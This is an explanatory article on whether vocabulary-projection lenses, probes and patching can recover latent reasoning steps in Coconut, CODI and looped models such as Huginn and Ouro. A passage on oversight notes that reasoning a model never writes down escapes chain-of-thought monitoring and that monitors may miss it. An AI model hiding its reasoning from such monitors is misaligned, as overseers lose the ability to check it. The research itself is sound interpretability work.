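# Do interpretability methods work on models that learned latent reasoning during pretraining?

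## Reasoning inside a model, and how different models acquire it

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of several tens of thousands of entries. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns every token into a vector, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position a layer does two things: an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. The vector for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state h by an output matrix W, which has one row for each entry in the vocabulary, and so obtains a score for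 every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(W h)

Developers pretrain such a model on a large body of text by adjusting its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They minimise the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset that developers choose for a specific purpose.

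If Mira buys 4 boxes of 6 pens each and gives away 5 pens, finding how many she has left takes two steps, 6 × 4 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 19. Many models do better on such problems when they write out the steps before the answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Once the model has written "24", that number is part of its input, and only the subtraction remains. Writing also gives the model more computation, because it runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. A model that must answer immediately has only one pass through its layers after the question ends.

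Some models still answer "19" at once. They may have memorised the problem, used a shortcut, or computed 24 in their hidden states and used it without writing it, which is latent reasoning. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the answer alone, so they try to read the hidden states, most often by converting them into scores over the vocabulary and checking whether "24" ranks high. The reliability of such a reading may depend on how the model learned latent reasoning.

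### Several steps in one pass

An ordinary pretrained transformer can take more than one reasoning step to produce a single token. Its layers run in sequence, so an early layer can compute the product and a later one can subtract 5 from it. The work can also be spread across positions. The hidden state at "boxes" may already encode 24, and attention can copy it to the last position. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) cite two earlier studies of such computation in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Yang and colleagues (2024) recovered the intermediate answer to two-hop questions, which ask for a fact about a fact, from a model's hidden states. Biran and colleagues (2024) intervened in the process by moving hidden states back to earlier layers.

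Ordinary pretraining does not define such steps. The next-token loss applies to the last layer's output, so any intermediate value is a by-product of predicting text well.

### Latent tokens learned from written solutions

Two methods, Coconut and CODI, teach a model to reason in latent tokens. In normal generation, the model picks one word from its output probabilities and uses only that word's embedding as its next input. With a latent token, the model skips picking a word and uses its last hidden state as the next input. A special marker after the question starts this latent mode, and a second marker ends it before the answer.

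Both methods need training problems with correct step-by-step written solutions (gold reasoning traces). Three datasets recur in this work. GSM8k-Aug contains about 385,000 arithmetic word problems, made by using GPT-4 to extend the grade-school problems in GSM8k, with solutions reduced to bare equations. In PrOntoQA, the model must use a hierarchy of "every X is a Y" statements to decide whether an entity belongs to a category, which takes six steps. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built for their paper, has similar problems that take three to six steps but include more paths that don't lead to the answer.

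Coconut, Hao and colleagues' method, starts from a pretrained GPT-2 and removes the written steps in stages. It replaces each step with two latent tokens on arithmetic and with one on the two logic datasets. The curriculum would change the problem about the pens as follows.

1. In the initial stage the model learns to write both equations and then the answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
2. Two latent tokens replace "6 × 4 = 24". The model must still write "24 − 5 = 19" and the answer.
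3. Four latent tokens replace both equations, and only the answer remains as text.
4. For longer problems the curriculum goes on to six latent tokens, and a last stage deletes whatever written steps are left.

At every stage the loss covers only the text after the latent tokens, but the gradient still flows back through those tokens because they are ordinary vectors. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective trains a latent token to help predict what follows, not to compress the step it replaced. But in the second stage of the example, the text that follows begins with "24", the result of the deleted step. The trace therefore still supervises the latent tokens through the next written equation.

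The staged use of traces accounts for much of the result. On GSM8k, the full method reached 34.1% accuracy, compared with 16.5% for a GPT-2 trained to answer directly and 42.9% for one trained to write out its steps. When Hao and colleagues trained the model in the final format from the start, accuracy fell to 14.4%. Removing the written steps in stages without adding latent tokens gave 21.6%. The latent tokens therefore improved accuracy, but at this scale the model did not learn to use them from questions and answers alone.

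Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, dispense with the stages. They train one network in two modes at the same time, so that it serves as its own teacher. In the teacher mode the network receives the question and learns to produce the written trace and the answer, with the usual next-token loss on both. In the student mode it runs through six latent tokens and then answers, with a loss on the answer only; a small two-layer network processes each hidden state before it goes back in as input. A third loss ties the modes together at a single position, the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"). There the training pulls the student's hidden state towards the teacher's at every layer:

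L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

L_KD is the absolute difference between the two hidden states, averaged over layers, and α, β and γ are fixed weights. No gradient flows from this term into the teacher's side, so it only pulls the student's hidden state toward the teacher's.

Shen and colleagues also drop the last written step from the training data. If the text included "24 − 5 = 19", the teacher could copy 19 to the answer, and its hidden state at the colon would contain little else. When the text stops at "6 × 4 = 24", the teacher must do the subtraction, so the state that the student imitates depends on the intermediate result. The method reached 43.7% on GSM8k with GPT-2, nearly level with the 44.1% of a model that wrote its steps. With the larger Llama-3.2-1B, it reached 55.6%, against 61.6% for the model that wrote its steps.

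The original CODI recipe aligns the model with its teacher at only one token, after all the reasoning, so no individual latent token has a target. Descriptions elsewhere can suggest otherwise. For example, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes alignment with the teacher "at specific reasoning steps". Alignment at each step would determine what each latent token should contain, whereas alignment at the end doesn't constrain how the model divides the work among its six latent tokens.

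### Loops learned in pretraining

A looped model applies the same block of layers several times for each token, and each application is one loop. Extra loops add computation without adding weights or text. Coconut and CODI lengthen the sequence with latent tokens, whereas a looped model does its extra computation at the position of each ordinary token. Most interpretability research on looped models studies two of them.

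Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a model of 3.5 billion parameters, and pretrained it on about 800 billion tokens. It has three parts: a prelude of two layers, a recurrent block of four and a coda of two. For each stretch of training text the procedure runs like this:

1. The prelude turns the tokens into vectors e.
2. The recurrent block starts from a state of pure random noise, s₀.
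3. The block computes sᵢ from sᵢ₋₁ and e, so that each loop receives the text afresh.
4. After r loops the coda and the output matrix turn the final state into next-token probabilities.

The number of loops, r, varies at random during training, with a mean of 32. A forward pass with 32 loops goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, only eight of which are distinct. Training computes the next-token loss once, on the coda's output after the last loop, and backpropagates the gradient through only the last eight loops. This objective doesn't specify what the state should contain after an intermediate loop, such as the fifth of 32. However, because r changes between batches, the coda is trained to decode states from many different depths.

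The loops contribute to Huginn's ability. On GSM8k, with worked examples in the prompt and strict marking, it scored zero with one loop and 34.8% with 32. The model could write out its steps in that test, so the gain shows that loops improve each written token but doesn't establish that the loops themselves work through a solution step by step.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a looped model with versions of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro loops its entire stack of layers, 24 in the smaller version and 48 in the larger. Its developers started with eight loops but reduced the number to four because training was unstable. The first loop receives the token embeddings, and each later loop receives only the final state from the previous loop.

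Ouro's loss is also quite different from Huginn's. After every loop the output matrix produces a next-token prediction, and every one of these predictions has a loss. A small exit gate estimates after each loop how likely it is that the model should stop there. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the chances of stopping at loops one to four are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the last loop taking what remains. These chances p(t) weight the losses ℓ(t) of the single loops:

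loss for one token = Σ p(t) ℓ(t) − β H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution, which is high when the probability is spread evenly across the loops. Subtracting it keeps the gate from putting all its weight on the last loop. In a later stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train the gate to stop when another loop no longer lowers the loss.

This objective puts the state after each Ouro loop in a form that the output matrix can read directly. It also trains all four loops to predict the same target, the next token of the text. Just before the answer in the pens problem, that target is "19" for every loop. An early loop may well represent 24 in some way, but the loss doesn't reward representing it in a way that the output matrix would decode as "24".

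Some evidence suggests that looping helps with composition in particular. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models store about the same amount of knowledge, roughly two bits per parameter, but looped models do much better on tasks that require combining facts.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls Ouro's design a carry loop, because the prompt survives only inside the state, and Huginn's a re-read loop. The two models also differ in size, data and vocabulary, so a contrast between readings of Huginn and Ouro is not enough to show that the loop is the cause. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison, though only of performance, in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. They trained both designs from scratch at 730 million parameters on the same data, and the Huginn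 design did better on all ten of their benchmarks.

Developers can also add loops to a finished model. LoopUS, one of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues examined, is a conversion of Qwen3-1.7B, and Rec-OLMo is a conversion of OLMo-2. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) fine-tuned converted versions of Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B. As in Huginn, they ran a random number of loops and applied a loss after the last one. They also penalized the model for departing from its predictions before that fine-tuning. Converted models are an intermediate case, because their layers first learned to represent text without looping.

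### What the pretraining data contained

Looped models can't be assumed to have learned without gold traces, since Huginn's pretraining data included worked solutions to maths problems. Geiping and colleagues weighted the data towards code and mathematical reasoning and mixed instruction data directly into pretraining. Their appendix lists GSM8k itself, along with MetaMathQA and OpenMathInstruct, two large collections of problems with worked solutions, and Math-Step-DPO-10K, which deals with single solution steps. Their abstract could suggest otherwise, because it says that the approach needs no specialised training data, in contrast to methods based on chain of thought. That may be right about what looping requires, but it would be wrong as a description of Huginn's own data.

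Ouro's first six trillion training tokens were mostly web text, with some code and web mathematics. In the second stage, nearly a tenth of the 1.4 trillion tokens came from datasets made for supervised fine-tuning. The fourth stage added 90 billion tokens from more than twenty such datasets, and Zhu and colleagues state that these included samples in the form of question, chain of thought and answer. Together, the fine-tuning datasets supplied about 3% of all training tokens, and not all of that was step-by-step reasoning. However, much of this data came late in training, when developers are shaping a model's final abilities. These figures are for the base models. The separate Ouro-Thinking versions were also fine-tuned on 8.3 million more examples, largely of mathematics and code.

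Looped models therefore differ from Coconut and CODI in how their training uses reasoning traces. During pretraining, a looped model learns to predict the tokens of a worked solution one after another, as it does with any other text. Coconut removes the written steps and trains latent tokens to replace them, while CODI trains its latent tokens to reproduce the effect of having read the steps.

| Model | Where the loss applies | Are intermediate steps supervised? | Written solutions in the training data? |
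|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretrained transformer | Next token, after the last layer | No | Usually some, within web text |
| Coconut | Text that remains after the latent tokens | Indirectly, through the written steps that follow | Yes, a gold trace for every problem |
| CODI | Trace and answer in teacher mode; answer in student mode; hidden states at the token before the answer | Indirectly, through that one token | Yes, a gold trace for every problem |
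| Huginn | Next token, after the last loop and the coda | No | Yes, mixed into pretraining |
| Ouro (base models) | Next token, after every loop, weighted by the exit gate | No; all loops share one target | Yes, explicitly in the fourth stage |
| Converted Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B | Next token, after the last of a random number of loops | No | Depends on the original model and the later data |

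### Two questions about the methods

The strongest decoding results come from the fine-tuned models. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) recovered complete gold traces from the latent tokens of Coconut and CODI models for 65 to 93% of the GSM8k-Aug problems that the models solved. Decoding has been much less successful on Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports little evidence of a structured latent chain of thought in Huginn's hidden states on arithmetic, even with written steps suppressed, but does not rule one out.

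That contrast raises two questions. The first is whether the methods give correct results on models that learned latent reasoning during pretraining. Finding no intermediate steps in Huginn could mean that the model takes none on these problems, or that it represents them in a form that projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal. A positive result also needs checking, because a number can be decoded from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it.

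Training on gold traces may also make interpretability methods look more successful than they otherwise would, because it may push latent tokens towards the numbers that researchers later look for. Comparing Coconut with Huginn cannot settle this, because they differ in architecture, size and data as well as training signal, and Huginn's data also included written solutions. A proper test has to vary only the use of traces.

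The answers matter for oversight because developers and auditors now monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chains of thought. These are an imperfect record of the underlying computation, but, as Olszowiec and colleagues point out, reasoning that a model never writes down escapes such monitoring altogether. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge the same concern about their own architecture. A monitor for such a model would have to work from hidden states. If the monitor's developers had tested their method only on models like Coconut and CODI, they would not know whether detecting nothing meant that there was nothing to find.

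## What vocabulary projection computes and when its reading is valid

Vocabulary projection refers to methods that turn a hidden state into scores over the vocabulary. These methods all apply the model's own output matrix as the last step. They differ in what they do to the state before that, which determines the errors each is prone to.

### The logit lens

A transformer layer does not replace the hidden state at a position. It computes an update and adds it, so all layers write to one shared vector:

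hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state after layer i, and Fᵢ(hᵢ) is the update that the next layer adds. (The update also depends on earlier positions, which the notation omits.) The final state is therefore hᵢ plus the sum of all later updates. Before the model multiplies that sum by its output matrix W, it normalises it, which brings the vector to a standard scale:

p(next token) = softmax(W Norm(hᵢ + later updates))

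The logit lens simply drops the later updates:

LogitLens(hᵢ) = softmax(W Norm(hᵢ))

The name comes from "logit", the usual term for a score before the softmax.

This shortcut is plausible because the layers only add to the vector. Suppose layer 10 adds the direction that W associates with "24" and no later layer cancels it. That direction remains in the final sum, where W turns it into a high score, and applying W right after layer 10 gives a similar score. The approximation also improves with depth, because fewer updates are missing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) credits the method to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that the readings from GPT-2 approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer.

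However, training does not guarantee that this will work. An ordinary transformer's loss constrains only the final sum, so a middle layer can write the number 24 in a direction that W associates with another token, or with none, as long as a later layer converts it.

### A rotated state

A toy model with two-dimensional hidden states, three tokens and no normalisation can show the problem. The rows of the model's output matrix are (1, 0) for "8", (0, 1) for "16" and (−1, −1) for "the". The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its row and the hidden state. The state (3, 0.5) gives scores of 3, 0.5 and −3.5, which the softmax turns into a probability of about 0.92 for "8".

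Now suppose a middle layer stores the same state rotated by 90 degrees, as (−0.5, 3). The scores become −0.5, 3 and −2.5, and the logit lens gives "16" a probability of about 0.97. This reading is wrong, though its probability is higher than the correct token's was before the rotation. The rotation loses no information, since rotating the vector back recovers (3, 0.5) exactly.

### Correcting for the change of direction

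Belrose and colleagues train a correction for each layer, which they call the tuned lens. It multiplies the state by a matrix Aᵢ and adds a constant vector bᵢ before applying the logit lens:

TunedLensᵢ(hᵢ) = LogitLens(Aᵢhᵢ + bᵢ)

The two parts solve different problems. The logit lens treats the missing updates as zero, but real layers add something that is not zero on average, and bᵢ can stand in for that average. The matrix Aᵢ deals with changes of direction like the one in the toy model. To train both, researchers freeze the model and minimise the divergence between its final output and the reading, averaged over a large sample of text:

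D(p_final ‖ p_lens) = Σ p_final(v) log [p_final(v) / p_lens(v)]

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The training target is the model's own output, not the correct next token, so training doesn't reward the lens for predicting correct tokens that the model itself would not predict. If the later layers of the toy model turn the state back and then predict "8", training will produce the matrix that maps (x, y) to (y, −x). The tuned lens then converts (−0.5, 3) into (3, 0.5) and returns "8".

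A tuned lens may also remain usable after fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. Its readings diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. Fine-tuning for latent tokens could disrupt the lens more, because it feeds hidden states into layers that previously received only word embeddings.

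The Jacobian lens takes its correction from the model's later layers and needs no training. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic, mostly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ask how the final state would change if a hidden state changed slightly. To a first approximation, multiplying the small change by a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the answer. They compute this matrix for a thousand passages of text and take the average:

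Jᵢ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hᵢ(t), over passages, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(hᵢ) = softmax(W Norm(Jᵢhᵢ))

If Jᵢ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Because t′ includes later positions, a high score for "24" means that a state like this one tends to make the model output "24" at the current position or a later one. In the toy model, a later layer that rotates the state back has a derivative that maps (x, y) to (y, −x), so this lens also recovers "8".

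The averaging matters because later layers calculate as well as change directions. Suppose the toy model has to double a number in one prompt out of ten, and its later layers do this by turning (3, 0.5) into (−0.5, 3). In the other nine prompts they leave the state alone. The derivative from a doubling prompt would turn the "8" in the state into "16", which is the answer rather than the intermediate value. The average over all ten prompts turns (3, 0.5) into (2.65, 0.75), and "8" keeps a probability of about 0.87. Gurnee and colleagues say they average for this reason, to separate what a state generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses that state in one particular prompt.

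Averaging can also erase a reading. If the later layers turned the state left in half of all prompts and right in the other half, the two derivatives would cancel and Jᵢ would be zero. Each of the three tokens would then get a probability of one third, whatever the state contained.

The Patchscopes method (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself as the decoder. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) illustrates it with a prompt that asks for repetition. For the pens problem, the procedure would be as follows.

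1. Run the model on the problem and save the hidden state at "boxes" after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?".
3. At the question mark, replace the hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue. If it has picked up the pattern, it should write out whatever the inserted state represents.

The remaining layers translate the state, so the translation can be nonlinear and the output can be several tokens long. In the toy model, Patchscopes would return "8" if researchers inserted the rotated state before the layer that undoes the rotation, and "16" if they inserted it after. The coda lens for looped models similarly passes a state through the model's own final layers.

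| Method | What happens to the state before the output matrix | Source of the correction | Question that the reading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Normalisation only | None | What would the model predict if it stopped here? |
| Tuned lens | Aᵢhᵢ + bᵢ, then normalisation | Training to match the final output | What will the model predict at the end? |
| Jacobian lens | Jᵢhᵢ, then normalisation | Average derivative of the later layers | What does such a state tend to make the model say, now or later? |
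| Patchscopes | The model's remaining layers, in another prompt | The model itself | What does the model write when this state appears in a prompt of the researcher's choice? |

A reading of "24" from any of these methods can mislead for three independent reasons: the state may not contain 24, the number may have come up by chance, or the model may never use it. A method that finds nothing may have missed a step that the model took. Each of these four possibilities needs its own test.

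### Whether the decoded content is present

In the pens problem, a hidden state contains the product if the state changes when the product does. If there are 5 boxes instead of 4, something in the state should indicate 30 instead of 24. The logit lens fails this test in the toy model, where it returns "16" for a state that encodes 8.

Belrose and colleagues measured how far the logit lens departs from a model's final output. They averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over a large sample of text and compared it with the average from the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically made the tokens that the model predicts about 16 to 32 times too unlikely. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ about 75-fold in size, were only 0.0068 bits apart. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top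 token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

Those measurements are from 2023 and cover older models, so they don't establish how large the error would be on a current one. But they show that the logit lens can work in one model family and fail in another. Coconut and the smaller version of CODI build on GPT-2, the family in which nostalgebraist first found that the method works. The base model may therefore explain some of the success in decoding such systems, independently of any gold traces.

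The tuned lens has a much lower bias, but bias here only means departure from the model's final prediction. A lens that goes straight to the final answer, 19, doesn't help a researcher looking for the intermediate value, 24. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "Mars" before "red", whereas the tuned lens had "red" as its top token from 38% of the way through the network. They suggest that the trained map uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then returns the most likely token of that kind.

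A trained lens can return an answer without using the state at all. In the toy model, setting A to zero and b to (3, 0.5) makes the lens return "8" with probability 0.92 for every state, including random noise. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The tuned lens's matrix was nearly the identity there, and removing bᵢ made its readings almost the same as those of the logit lens. The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens at those layers because of the constant bᵢ.

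In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) test whether the tuned lens favors frequent words in early layers because of how it was trained. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent in English text, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They trained another lens in which the most frequent token contributed a thousand times fewer updates. That token still dominated the early readings, and they concluded that the readings reflect what early states contain. This result makes overexposure to frequent words an unlikely cause, but it doesn't separate the contribution of the state from that of bᵢ. When a state contains little information about the next token, the training objective favors a lens that predicts overall word frequencies, and the constant bᵢ can supply those. A frequent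 token in an early reading is therefore weak evidence about what that state contains.

The problem is worse for language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Barez and colleagues report that such systems often seem to reconstruct the original input and infer a plausible explanation from it. A system that recovered "4 boxes of 6 pens" from a hidden state could multiply the numbers itself and output 24, even if the other model had never computed the product.

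Linear probes give a check on presence that doesn't depend on the output matrix. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels:

p(label) = softmax(P h + c)

To look for the product in the pens problem, researchers would collect hidden states from many similar problems, label each state with its problem's product, and fit the matrix P and the constants c. If the probe identifies the product in new problems, the information is available in the states, whatever direction the model stores it in. Because P and c are fitted to the states, the probe would work even if the states were rotated.

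Even a linear probe can compute part of the answer itself. Suppose a state encodes only the logarithms of 6 and 4. A probe can give each possible product n the score 2 × log n × (log 6 + log 4) − (log n)², which is a linear function of the two encoded values. This score is highest at n = 24, so the probe would identify the correct product even though the model had not multiplied the numbers. With more complex probes, it is harder to rule out that the probe did the computation, so Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works.

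### Whether it beats a random baseline

Researchers who search many layers for a number will sometimes find it by accident. In their comparison of lenses, Gurnee and colleagues counted an intermediate concept as recovered if it appeared among the top k tokens at any layer. If a number has a 5% chance of appearing among the top tokens at each of a model's 24 layers, and the layers are independent, it will appear at least once in 71% of cases (1 − 0.95²⁴). Real layers are correlated, which lowers the figure, but searching several positions raises it. The rule is fair for comparing lenses, because each gets the same number of attempts, but a recovery rate on its own needs a chance baseline.

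For arithmetic, a good baseline is a number from another problem. If 30 appears in the readings for the pens problem nearly as often as 24 does, the lens has detected little more than that a number is likely to come next. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) require a token to rank better than chance, which they put at about half the vocabulary size, and an intervention along its direction to work. The rank requirement is easy to meet on arithmetic, because a state that encodes only "a number comes next" will make every number rank above most of the vocabulary.

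Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the standard baseline for probes, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They called the difference selectivity. If probes score 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones, selectivity is only five percentage points, and most of the accuracy on real labels comes from the probe's capacity to fit patterns. In an extreme case that the survey cites, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm.

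### Whether the model uses it

Decoding can't reveal whether any later layer takes up the 24 in a hidden state, so researchers change the state and observe the output. One way is to remove the component of the state h that lies along the decoded direction w:

h_new = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

In the toy model, removing the direction of "8" from (3, 0.5) leaves (0, 0.5). If the model's answer then gets worse, the component probably mattered. It may have mattered even if the answer stays the same, because the model may have a second copy of it elsewhere.

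What an intervention shows depends on its strength. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) multiply the subtracted component by 1, 3, 5 or 10 and report the strength that has the largest effect on the answer's probability. A strength of 1 removes the component, but a strength of 3 pushes the state far in the opposite direction, turning (3, 0.5) into (−6, 0.5). If the answer changes at that strength, the direction can influence the output, but this is weaker evidence that the original component did so.

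Activation patching can test a more specific prediction. Researchers replace a hidden state with one from another run and check whether the output changes as the decoded content implies. For example, they could take the state at "boxes" from a version of the problem with 5 boxes, where the product is 30, and insert it into the original run. If the model subtracts 5 from the value stored there, its answer should change from 19 to 25. If the answer didn't change, that would count against the reading, subject to the same caveat about copies.

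Even an answer of 25 could come from the later layers multiplying again, because the inserted state may also contain "5 boxes". To exclude this, researchers can replace only the component that the lens or probe identified as the product and leave the rest of the original state in place.

Gupta and colleagues used patching as an independent check on tuned-lens readings, which suggested that models answering multiple-choice questions first gather the permitted options (A to D) and only later choose among them. The researchers took hidden states from a run in which the model classified the sentiment of a sentence and inserted them into a run with a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when the states were inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted at a later one. The switch came at about the depth where the lens had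 placed the transition between the two phases, which supports the two-phase interpretation but does not confirm every token the lens returned.

Belrose and colleagues also require that a trained lens respond to the same features as the model. They removed the directions that most influence the tuned lens from the hidden states and found that these directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too. Gurnee and colleagues tested directions for individual tokens. On questions that link two facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output roughly twice as much as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses.

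### Whether the method would miss a step that is there

Vocabulary projection scores single tokens, so it can miss concepts that span several. Gurnee and colleagues found that for a question whose unstated intermediate was "photosynthesis", their lens could return at best the fragment "phot". The same problem arises with numbers in models that split them into digits, where 24 becomes "2" followed by "4". A reading at one position may show only the "2", which also begins 20, 27 and 250.

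They measured the effect on 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens did well on single tokens and much worse on longer concepts. Their alternative, the template lens, had a roughly constant success rate across lengths. To build it, they averaged the hidden states at points in text just before a given word, then used these averages to find the direction that best separates those points from points before other words. The template lens requires a list of candidate words in advance, which is a problem when researchers have no gold trace to compare with and don't know which steps to expect.

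A step may also lie in a part of the network that a lens can't read. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens returned mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the averaged derivative fails that far from the output. In looped models, the reading also depends on the lens's endpoint. Wang and Reid found that a Jacobian lens aimed at Ouro's final state returned punctuation for the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop returned meaningful content from the second loop on.

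To estimate how often a method misses steps, researchers need cases where they know the step occurs. Gurnee and colleagues approximated this with six sets of prompts that each required an intermediate concept absent from both the prompt and the expected output. The Jacobian lens recovered the most on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions linking two facts and large on arithmetic expressions that depend on the order of operations. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost nothing on two of the sets. These scores only estimate sensitivity, because a model can sometimes reach the answer by a shortcut, in which case an empty reading is correct.

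Comparing methods with one another can reveal misses without this knowledge. In a study of nine models that write out their reasoning, Li and colleagues counted a model as committed to an answer at a written step if the logit lens gave the correct answer token a probability above 0.3. Patchscopes gave the same result as the logit lens on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer. Only the logit lens detected the answer on 0.0% and 1.5% of steps, respectively, so only Patchscopes detected it on almost a quarter of steps.

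They take this as a sign that the logit lens is conservative, which is reasonable with respect to false detections. But the same figures suggest that the lens may miss a good deal, which matters to anyone trying to rule out hidden reasoning. Part of the gap may arise because the next token after a written step usually starts another sentence, so a lens geared to the next token would not be expected to show an answer that comes later. The extra computation in Patchscopes may also have produced some of the answers.

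The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of classifications in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark where Li and colleagues compared them. This agreement is limited evidence that the lenses are accurate, because both read out predictions of the next token and can miss the same things. The comparison also covered only the final answer, which corresponds to 19 in the pens problem. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on intermediate values, such as 24 in that problem, and the tuned lens recovered less than the logit lens on every or nearly every set of prompts. Agreement on final answers can't be used to estimate how many intermediate values both lenses would miss.

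## Decoding studies of models trained on written reasoning steps

Early attempts to decode latent tokens covered a handful of problems or looked for single intermediate values. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for whole solutions in four models: Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and of Llama-3.2-1B. All four reason in six latent tokens. They searched only the arithmetic problems of GSM8k-Aug, because early-stopping tests had shown that the models barely need their latent tokens on PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The models solved between 33% and 56% of the arithmetic test problems.

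These studies applied the logit lens only to final-layer states, so the reading shows the word the model would have written at that point, and no later layer could rotate the state. The result may still be unreadable, because neither method trains latent tokens to decode to particular words.

### Searching for a known trace

In one test problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 minutes to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. Coconut on GPT-2 answers 70. During latent reasoning, it computes seven states that can be read: state 0 at the marker that starts latent mode, and states 1 to 6 at the six latent tokens.

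The backtracking search takes the ten highest-ranked tokens of each state and works backwards from the answer.

1. The answer, 70, must be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. If the model answered correctly, it always is.
2. The last equation adds 30 and 40, so both must appear in the latent states. In this case 40 ranks first in state 4 and 30 ranks first in state 1.
3. The 40 comes from 5 × 8, so both operands must appear before state 4. They rank second and third in state 3.
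4. The 30 comes from 10 × 3, so these two must appear before state 1. They rank third and second in state 0.

The search counts the trace as found because every number appears in a possible order. It ignores the operators because the lens rarely shows any in these latent tokens. So a hit doesn't establish that the model multiplied 10 by 3. When a number takes several tokens, the search also accepts the first nonzero integer token as the whole number, so "5" can stand for 0.5.

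For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the original gold trace in 54% of correctly answered problems. Many problems have other valid solutions, and with those from a companion dataset included, the median is five per problem. Accepting any of these raised the figure to 65%. It rose to 93% when numbers from the question could serve as operands without appearing in the latent states. The other three models reached 65 to 71% when question numbers could be used this way and 8 to 17% when they could not.

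The allowance adds 28 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2 and roughly 50 to 60 for the other three models, so the headline range of 65 to 93% depends on it. With the allowance, the search has to find only two numbers in the puzzle problem, 30 and 40, instead of six. It would have to find only one in the problem about the pens, 24, and none in a one-step problem.

Letting the search take numbers from the question is reasonable because attention can fetch 10 and 3 straight from there, so the model doesn't need to copy them into a latent token first. Shen and colleagues had also found operands among the input tokens that CODI's latent tokens attend to most. But for three of the four models, this means the search recovers only the intermediate results from the latent states and takes the rest of the trace from the question. CODI on GPT-2 is typical. On a problem with the trace 2 × 30 = 60,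 60 ÷ 4 = 15, 5 × 15 = 75, its latent states show 60 and then 15, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found no sign that they encode the numbers from the question.

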